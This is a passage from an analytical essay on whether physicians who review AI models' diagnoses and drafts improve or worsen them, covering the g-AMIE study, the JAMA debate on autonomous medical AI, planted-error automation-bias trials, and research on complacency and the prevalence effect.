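The harmful edits may have happened because g-AMIE's drafts left less to correct. A reviewer who edited every draft the same way would have had fewer chances to improve g-AMIE's and more chances to make them worse. Many edits also shortened the text. Reviewers often deleted g-AMIE's reasons for its list of possible diagnoses, and a rater with a scoring sheet might mark down a shorter note that a busy colleague would welcome. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the reviewers and raters had different ideas of what the note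 was for. Distrust of machines is unlikely to explain the harmful edits, because the reviewers weren't told which drafts came from a machine, though g-AMIE's longer notes may have given it away.

Some evidence favours the reviewers. About one in eight of g-AMIE's notes contained an invented or misremembered detail, a rate similar to that in the clinicians' notes, and the researchers say that reviewers consistently corrected g-AMIE's errors of this kind. In one case the system missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so played down an inflamed gallbladder. Reviewers also refused to send the draft message in 4 of the 60 cases. A refusal could protect a patient even if the edits to the note were useless, and a rating of the edits wouldn't measure that protection.

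Review took around 60% of the time that physicians had spent on full consultations by text in an earlier study. It would give a clinic some factual corrections and a chance to stop a bad message but, on these ratings, no better diagnoses. I would not put much weight on the exact balance of 4 to 13, since the patients were actors and the outcome was an opinion. But the study is some of the most direct evidence available on whether physicians improve a strong model's draft, and it gives little support to the idea that they do.

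### The argument for leaving the physician out

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay titled "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" Its authors were Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and the businessmen Neal and Vinod Khosla. They predict that superior autonomous systems will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030.

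They claim that models already match or outperform physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and physicians who rely on them lose practice. They then argue, citing Vaccaro's meta-analysis, that once a model is consistently better than physicians, a physician who corrects it will make the results worse.

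Medical Economics reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. A hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, says Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health-care holdings. Companies like Curai would benefit if regulators stopped requiring a physician to approve each decision. The authors' interests are a reason to look closely at which studies they counted, but don't refute their argument.

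Models have outperformed physicians in several studies. In one, an earlier version of Google's system interviewed actors in 159 simulated consultations. Expert physicians rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for physicians. In another, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did on 56 difficult cases, although the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

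Other recent studies found smaller gaps under fairer conditions. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study in *Science* that used the records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. OpenAI's o1-preview found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, while two attending physicians did so in 55% and 50%. A German system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated emergency cases, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, while four specialists reached 78.1%. According to the essay, a few studies since 2024 still found that physicians did as well as models or better, for example on cases with unusual features.

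All of these studies compared a model with physicians who didn't have it. They support the claim that models are better than physicians at certain tasks, but not the claim that review makes a model's answers worse, because no one reviewed them. For the second claim, the essay relies heavily on the meta-analysis and on Goh's trial of GPT-4, in which the physicians had a chatbot but no draft to check.

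The authors also treat older studies unevenly. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which had found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Goh's trial also used an old version. The authors could reply that a newer model would only do better. That is a good reply for the model working alone, but it is less convincing for physicians with a model, who have had nearly three more years to learn how to use one.

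Emanuel gives a simpler version of the argument in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. He says that if a model is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it can also introduce errors, and the better the model, the more likely it is that a correction is a mistake. His reasoning is sound and matches the earlier break-even arithmetic. With such a model, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors does more harm than good if they also spoil just 0.07% of the correct outputs.

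But Emanuel's conclusion depends mostly on the figure of 99.9%, and doesn't follow from the model being better than the physician. If a model is wrong in 20% of cases, the same reviewer would make matters worse only by spoiling more than 15% of the correct outputs. The g-AMIE result suggests that harmful edits may be common even when a model is far from perfect, so the conclusion might hold for models well below 99.9%.

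Chess, which the authors offer as a precedent, shows how those two claims differ. According to Medical Economics, an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. If so, for as many as twelve years, computers may have been stronger than people while a person could still improve on a computer's play. Radiology may be in a similar position now. The authors exclude it from their argument, saying that AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians there and that the combination works best.

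Another reason they give to expect a high false-correction rate is that people distrust algorithms. About 75% of studies on the subject found that people tend to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and experts do so most. But in the patient-message simulation described earlier, physicians let two-thirds of the errors through and mostly said they trusted the drafts. Physicians may well defer too much on routine messages and too little on diagnoses, where they have more professional pride at stake, but nobody seems to have tested the same physicians on both.

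### What the critics say

The American Medical Association is the largest organisation of American physicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want treatment from a language model. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The same week, the association published a framework that makes human connection, clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology lasting duties of a physician.

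Much of this is irrelevant to the essay, which is about thinking tasks. A physician can comfort a patient without having the power to overrule a diagnosis. Patients may prefer a physician's involvement, and that matters, but their preference isn't evidence of how many errors the physician removes. An organisation of physicians also has an obvious interest in keeping physicians necessary.

Whyte's criticisms of the evidence are stronger. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he objected that many of the studies were simulations or were not blinded, and that not all of them supported the thesis. He also cited a February 2026 study in which most patients couldn't communicate effectively with language models, and so didn't benefit from the information the models could provide. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the forecast concerned the next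 four years. This is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but in making it he concedes that the forecast goes beyond the evidence.

The study of patients and language models seems to be the Oxford study that Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, also cited against the essay. Wachter accepts that models given well-chosen facts will often beat physicians, and that physicians may sometimes even hinder them. But he doubts that a model can extract those facts from a patient who doesn't know which ones matter. In the Oxford study, models did much worse when laypeople described the case than when the models received the written case directly.

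In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness from a written account, and might turn "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache. They said a real patient would have told the model that it was the worst headache. They're right that the study didn't test real patients, but neither did one of their two counterexamples, in which Google's interviewing system talked to actors who had studied a script. The other, which they consider even more impressive, involved real patients, and its results appear below.

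Sumant Ranji, a physician, makes a more general objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He draws on the distinction in health-care research between processes, such as ordering the right test, and outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Hospitals have spent decades improving processes and have often found that patients were no better off. Most of the studies in the essay measure processes. Ranji mentions a trial in Kenyan clinics where a model's advice improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

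Ranji's objection also applies to defenders of review. A physician's approval is a process too, and the studies above don't show that it improves patients' outcomes compared with a model acting alone. Unproven benefits may still be a reason not to remove the physician, but only because removing the physician by mistake could be hard to reverse.

### Evidence from real patients

The essay's supporters can cite two studies with real patients. In a randomised trial from 2023, people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin either with a voice-based AI system or under a physician's usual care. Those using the system reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care. This is a good result, but adjusting one drug towards a measurable target is a narrow task, and the trial had no group in which a physician checked the system's doses.

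The other study is Zeltzer's analysis of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient in a structured chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the recommendation then saw the patient and decided what to do. Judges rated the physicians' decisions worse than the system's recommendations. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite the study to show that a model can outperform a physician who has its advice, even when the facts come straight from patients.

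The result deserves weight, but some physicians may not have read the recommendations they had access to. Those who didn't were practising alone, as some of Goh's physicians may have been. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The visits were to a virtual urgent care clinic, mostly for respiratory and urinary complaints, and the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. In 21% of cases, the system wasn't confident enough to recommend anything and left the decision to the physician, which is escalation. The study therefore can't show how the system would do if it had to handle every patient alone.

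Emanuel accepts that few studies have taken place in real clinics. He told Southwick that the main obstacle is the lack of regulations, liability rules and payment rules for a model that acts by itself. The obstacle is partly circular, because a hospital that requires a physician to approve every decision can't easily find out what would have happened without that approval.

Axios reports that, in the week of the essay, the US Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper on evaluating medical devices that use generative AI much as physicians are evaluated. Physicians pass examinations and then practise under supervision. Models already do well in examinations, so more examinations would add little. A period of supervised practice would be more useful if the hospital recorded both the model's original recommendation and the physician's decision, and followed up disagreements where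 the physician overruled the model as well as those where the physician gave way.

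## How far does a wrong suggestion mislead a trained professional?

To test how physicians respond to a wrong answer, researchers can plant errors in a model's advice and compare physicians who see the errors with physicians who see the advice unaltered. The trials in the previous section can't show this because none of them controlled when the model was wrong. In experiments with planted errors, a wrong suggestion often leads people to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right, although the accuracy of some experienced specialists falls very little. It is less clear from these experiments whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine. Errors are also far more common in the experiments than they should be in a clinic.

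### Planted errors in GPT-4o's advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the most direct test with a language model, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual references and recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since replaced.

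The researchers offered a randomly chosen half of the physicians the model's original recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial record in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them. The physicians could choose whether to read the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group read it.

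Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave the physicians with unaltered advice an average of 84.9% and those whose advice contained planted errors 73.3%. The raw difference is 11.6 percentage points, but Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), from a statistical model that tries to account for differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily put slightly stronger physicians in one of them. Since the adjustment widened the gap, the group with the errors would presumably have done a little better if both had received the same advice.

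The physicians' choice of the single most likely diagnosis followed the same pattern. The averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, a raw difference of 14.4 points and an adjusted difference of 18.3. This outcome largely measures the same thing as the overall score because, according to MedPath, the best top diagnosis earned 18 points and each other plausible diagnosis on the list earned one.

Both differences understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they average over all six cases, and only three contained errors. Each group gave 132 answers (22 physicians times six cases). Judging by the averages, the group with planted errors was offered 66 wrong recommendations and got the equivalent of 19 fewer top diagnoses right. If all the lost diagnoses were in the cases with errors, about 29% of the wrong recommendations made a physician miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right.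 If the physicians read only 70% of the wrong recommendations, the figure is about 41% of those they read. These are rough estimates from unadjusted averages, but they would be more useful to a hospital than a 14-point difference in a composite score.

The 20 hours of training didn't prevent the effect. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether warnings help.

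### Bad advice or automated advice?

The trial had no group that worked without advice. Its registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), confirms that both groups had GPT-4o. In the three altered cases, one group received a wrong answer and the other received a right one. The gap between their results therefore combines the harm from the wrong answer with the loss of the right one, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

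Other studies included an unaided comparison, and they suggest that much of the harm is real. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their accuracy without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of this research, describes another experiment, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read alone. The absence of a prompt seems to have reassured the readers, even though the AI had made no false statement.

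Qazi's trial also can't show whether physicians would have resisted the same mistake from a person, because both groups got their advice from the same machine and only its accuracy differed. The effect it found may therefore come from inaccurate information in general rather than from automation in particular. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also start looking for findings that fit it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

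To learn whether physicians were misled by the bad information alone or also by extra trust in the model, researchers would need another group that received the same wrong recommendations but believed a colleague had written them. If diagnostic accuracy fell as much in that group, the cause would be the bad information, while a smaller drop would mean that physicians trusted the model more than a colleague. The supposed colleague would also need a reputation for accuracy similar to the model's, because it is reasonable to trust a better adviser more.

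In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-ray cases to 265 physicians, of whom 138 were radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

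Wrong advice made both radiologists and other physicians much less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought a machine had produced it, but this didn't stop them from following it. A hospital therefore can't assume that physicians who are sceptical about AI will be harder to mislead.

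These results support the objection but don't quite settle it for language models. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, and the label's effect among the non-radiologists was close to statistical significance (p = 0.08), so a modest effect remains possible. The advice was also a diagnosis of an X-ray, whereas a chatbot can argue for its answer at length. A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared the two labels again but used only correct advice, so it didn't test the effect of wrong suggestions.

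Even if the objection is right, hospitals still have reason for concern, because a missed diagnosis is just as bad for the patient when a colleague's letter would have misled the physician too. Gaube and colleagues also point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, but may see software's advice before they do. A model can give advice first for every patient, so physicians who trust models and colleagues equally could still make more errors with a model.

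### Breast imaging, then and now

The best-known figures on wrong suggestions come from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, which is now mostly of historical interest because it involved no language model or other working AI. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

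*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 20 radiology residents. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, another older model, to write 15 invented cases, each with a description of the images and an estimated risk of cancer, and two radiologists checked them. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case, and half of all the estimates they saw were wrong.

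| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms, 2023 (BI-RADS category)** | | |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| **Written cases, 2026 (what to do next)** | | |
| Residents in years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
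| Residents in years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The mammography results are much worse than any in Qazi's trial. One likely reason is that the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, while Qazi's physicians could leave the advice unread. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories also have no sharp boundary between them, so a reader who is unsure between two can adopt the suggested one without feeling that anything is wrong. That is harder to do when the choice is between two diseases.

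Surprisingly, a wrong estimate barely affected residents in their fourth and fifth years, while very experienced radiologists' scores fell by more than a third of the scale. The difference between the tasks may explain this. The residents read a written description of the findings, so they could see that an estimate of low risk didn't fit. The radiologists had to find the abnormality in an image and judge it. If so, the residents' result may not apply to real images, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn against assuming that it does.

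The junior residents did worst in the cases of cancer, where the right answer mattered most. They recommended the right next step 92% of the time with a suitable estimate, but 48% of the time when the estimate made cancer look less likely. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 25 answers in each condition, from ten residents. The senior residents had more years of training and had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

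Residents often seemed to suspect the wrong estimates. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI was 4 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong. But among the answers that put a case in the correct BI-RADS group despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% chose the next step that the estimate implied. Some of these residents apparently noticed the error but didn't correct it, so it wouldn't count towards their catch rate. Clinicians who are asked whether they trust each output might therefore report plenty of doubt and still let errors through.

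### Evidence from real consultations

A trial with real patients provides evidence that physicians resist a model's influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model, at two hospitals in western China. Patients answered PreA's questions on a phone before seeing a specialist. PreA then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read for an average of 15 seconds before the consultation. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, and a third of the patients did not use PreA before their consultation.

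The researchers tested whether specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. They took 576 notes from consultations with a PreA report and 300 from consultations without one, and trained a program on two-thirds of the notes to tell the two kinds apart. On the remaining notes, its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it identified with how often its PreA labels were correct, was 0.57, about what a coin toss would score on this mix of notes. The researchers also found no significant differences when they compared the histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments separately.

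Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists didn't directly adopt the model's content. It is reasonable evidence that they didn't copy its wording, but the researchers had them read the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste the text into the record.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether wrong suggestions misled anyone. The researchers planted no errors, and PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in 67% of the cases they compared. In most of the others, the specialist had left the diagnosis blank, and outright disagreement in any part of the notes was rare, at 3% to 6%. When a physician would have reached PreA's diagnosis anyway, the note looks the same whether the physician thought independently or just went along. Automation bias would be visible only in cases where PreA was wrong, and the researchers didn't analyze those separately.

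The specialists' opinions also suggest that the reports had some influence. About 65% said PreA was useful for their decisions, and most of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Consultations with PreA were 29% shorter, at just over three minutes. Perhaps the suggestions were good and the specialists used them sensibly. A better test of whether wrong suggestions misled them would have independent physicians find the reports with mistakes and check whether the same mistakes appeared in the specialists' notes.

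### From planted errors to rare ones

Wrong suggestions made up 25% of the total in Gaube's experiment, 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment and 50% in both Qazi's altered set and the residents' cases. Researchers use such high rates because rare errors take many cases to study. Physicians in Qazi's trial received 66 wrong recommendations. If only 2% of the advice had been wrong, the researchers would have needed 3,300 recommendations to include 66 wrong ones. At 12.5 minutes a case, that would have taken nearly 700 hours of physicians' time.

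An experiment of this kind can estimate how often a wrong suggestion misleads clinicians, but not how often patients are harmed, because that also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that 29% of wrong recommendations lead to a misdiagnosis that a correct recommendation would have prevented, as in the rough calculation above. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, there would be about 6 such misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients. That is still a lot of patients for a large hospital, but it is far below the 14 in 100 in the trial.

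A fall in accuracy when half the advice is wrong doesn't show that physicians would be better off without the model, because the model may help them when it errs less often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that right advice raises the share of correct diagnoses by 5 percentage points over working alone, and that wrong advice lowers it by 25. If half the advice is wrong, physicians do 10 points worse on average than they would alone. If 5% is wrong, they do 3.5 points better. With a gain of g from right advice and a loss of h from wrong advice, the two balance when the share of wrong advice is g/(g + h), which here is about 17%. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier studies, likewise concludes that clinicians can do worse with advice than alone when it is wrong often enough and they trust it.

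These calculations assume that physicians would be as likely to follow a wrong suggestion when errors are rare as they were in the experiments, which may not be true. Participants who spot one planted error may read the next recommendation more suspiciously, so the experiments could make people look more careful than they are in a clinic where the model is nearly always right. But physicians may also take more care with real patients, whom a wrong answer could harm, than with invented ones. We don't know which effect is larger.

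A good model's real errors may also differ from the ones researchers choose to plant. They probably cluster in unusual or difficult cases, where the physician is also least sure of the answer. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice had relatively little effect with one of their X-rays but a large effect with two that had abnormalities where readers often miss them, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. If the cases that are difficult for models are also difficult for physicians, physicians will miss a larger share of a model's real errors than of errors planted in ordinary cases. Researchers could test this by showing physicians a model's genuine mistakes instead of planted ones.

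## Do people check less as a tool proves reliable?

People tend to look less closely for faults they seldom find. Psychologists have shown this in flight simulators and luggage searches, and radiologists reading mammograms show the same pattern. It is much less certain how far this holds for professionals who read a model's drafts every day for months. Checking less can also be a sensible response to a better tool, so an increase in missed errors doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

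### Watching a machine that seldom fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

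After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine performed at a constant level were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine's performance kept changing. This suggests that people relax when a machine behaves predictably. It is often taken to mean that people check a machine less as it gets more reliable, but it doesn't show that directly, because the constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor.

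When the participants only had to monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They evidently could see the failures, but missed them when they also had to attend to the steering and the fuel. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also ties complacency to other tasks competing for a person's attention. It found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. A physician answering messages between patients has such competing tasks, whereas the transcriptionists who corrected dictated notes had no other task.

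In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with the work they are worst at. Engineers automate what they know how to automate, and the operator gets the rest, which includes watching for rare failures. She cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep effective visual attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to look at the display, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a physician who must click a button to approve a draft can click it without noticing what the draft says.

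Bainbridge pointed out that a plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. The operator can't follow all the computer's decisions as it makes them, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor test of the computer's results.

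This argument raises a serious problem when a physician reviews a diagnosis by a language model that diagnoses better than the physician does. It matters less for a sentence about test results, which the physician can compare with the record without being more capable than the model. The half-hour limit may not apply to drafts either, because the physician has to make a decision about each one and, unlike with a gauge, can read it at any time.

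### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

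The total number of misses fell even though the miss rate rose. In 1,000 pictures, people would miss 35 of 500 tools in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second.

When a model improves, its reviewer may catch a smaller share of its errors and still let fewer through. Suppose a model makes errors in 200 of 1,000 drafts and its reviewer catches 60% of them, so 80 get through. A better model makes errors in only 50 drafts, and the reviewer, who now sees few mistakes, catches 40%, so 30 get through. Even if the reviewer stopped checking, 50 would get through, still fewer than the original 80.

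A smaller improvement could let more errors through. If the new model made errors in 150 drafts and the catch rate fell to 40%, 90 errors would get past the reviewer instead of 80. Ignoring any errors the reviewer introduces, an improvement is certain to help only if the new model makes no more errors than used to get past the reviewer, here 80 per 1,000 drafts.

The prevalence effect seems to occur because people want more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people were much more inclined to answer that there was no target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. False alarms also usually fall at low prevalence.

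For a reviewer of drafts, this would mean that the catch rate and the false-correction rate both fall as the model improves. The fall in false corrections is useful. Suppose the model errs in 2% of drafts. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the reviewer misses 6 more errors per 1,000 drafts, but if the false-correction rate also falls from 2% to 1%, the reviewer makes about 10 fewer false corrections.

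Laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for this kind of work, so I trust its direction more than its size. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which repeatedly confirmed that targets were rare. Professionals seldom get such prompt feedback on a draft. The smaller studies also tended to report bigger effects, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

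Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes start counting borderline cases as targets. A reviewer who rarely sees a false statement might likewise start "correcting" sentences that were fine, though this is only a guess.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the later session. The session may have differed from normal work in other ways, such as having fewer interruptions, so rarity might not account for the whole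 difference.

A reviewer can also catch common errors while missing a rare kind, and an overall catch rate would not show the difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A physician might therefore catch the misspelled drug names that turn up every week but overlook the one draft in several thousand that contains another patient's results.

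People may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If the same is true of people reading drafts, a reminder that errors are possible may have little effect an hour later.

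### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied people who received recommendations and could overrule them, whereas participants in visual search experiments look for the target themselves. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each and select candidates by mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answer for each. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

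Each recruiter was randomly assigned an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, a perfect one, or none. These were prediction algorithms, not language models. Recruiters were told how accurate their algorithm was and tried it on eight applications with feedback. The results below come from the 32 applications that followed and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

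| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the better algorithm spent about as long on each application, and opened about as many sections of it, as recruiters with no algorithm. "Falling asleep" is therefore a rather strong description, and it might be more accurate to say that the weaker algorithm made people unusually careful.

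Dell'Acqua concludes that the better algorithm led to less accurate decisions, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap in correct decisions was only one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The difference was larger on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the p-value was still between 0.05 and 0.06.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, suspects that the difference in accuracy wouldn't appear in a repeat of the experiment, though he thinks the difference in time is more likely to. He also noticed that the descriptions of the two algorithms differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better algorithm had performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" with "some mistakes". We can't tell whether they were responding to the number or the words.

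Collins points out that recruiters would have done better by accepting every recommendation from the better algorithm. It was right 85% of the time alone, while recruiters who could overrule it were right 74% of the time.

Because each decision was a yes or no, the averages in the table allow a rough estimate of how often the recruiters overruled each algorithm. With the 85% algorithm, they overruled about 52% of the wrong recommendations and 22% of the right ones. With the 75% algorithm, they overruled about 95% of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones.

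A catch rate of 95% is surprisingly high for people who were right only 72% of the time alone, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figure. The weaker algorithm's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Still, both rates were lower with the better algorithm, as I would expect from the visual search research.

On the same estimate, the recruiters with the better algorithm made about 256 wrong decisions per 1,000 applications. About 72 came from following a wrong recommendation and 184 from overruling a right one. Inattention can explain some of the 72, but most of the errors came from trusting the algorithm too little. If recruiters followed wrong recommendations and overruled right ones at the same rates, their review would reduce errors only if the algorithm were wrong more than about 30% of the time, twice its actual error rate.

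The experiment lasted about an hour, and the recruiters knew from the start how good their algorithm was. It therefore tested how people respond to a stated level of reliability, not how their habits change as a tool proves reliable. Its closest evidence on changing habits is a comparison of the first 16 scored applications with the last 16. With the weaker algorithm, the extra time recruiters spent fell from about 12 seconds to 8 but their accuracy hardly changed, so they seem to have become quicker at the task without becoming careless.

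### Months of using a language model

Very few studies seem to have followed the same professionals through months of work with a language model. Most of the clinical experiments described earlier lasted a single session, and the scribe pilot at Davis covered two months. The New York data cover most of a year but give only one overall rate of draft use, so we can't tell from them whether someone who read drafts carefully in the first month still did so in the tenth.

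A hospital can't identify complacency from its editing records alone, because a fall in editing has several possible causes. Suppose a physician corrects errors in 6% of drafts in January and 3% in June. If the model made errors in 12% of drafts throughout, the physician's catch rate has fallen from 50% to 25%. But if the hospital installed a better model in March that halved the error rate to 6%, the catch rate is still 50%.

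Shorter reading times are also ambiguous, because people get faster with practice, as the recruiters did. If the most sceptical clinicians stop using the drafts after a few weeks, the remaining users will appear more trusting even if nobody has changed their habits. Researchers need to know which drafts were wrong at the start and end of the period, and to compare how the same people handled them at both points.

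Surveys that ask workers how often they verify a model's output can't fill this gap, especially when a company with an interest in the answer paid for them. People may not know how carefully they read and, like the physicians in the patient-message simulation, can't report errors they missed.

### When it makes sense to check less

A person who checks a better tool less often may be spending the time where it does more good. Dell'Acqua models this choice with simple mathematics. A recruiter sees the machine's signal about a candidate and can follow it or investigate. Investigating always reveals the right answer but reduces the recruiter's payoff by C. If a correct decision is worth 1, the recruiter gains by investigating only when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds C.

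A more accurate machine gives more nearly certain signals, so the recruiter investigates fewer cases. The table shows the model's results with C set at 0.1 and equal numbers of good and bad candidates. The last column adds the recruiter's errors, each counted as 1, to the cost of investigating.

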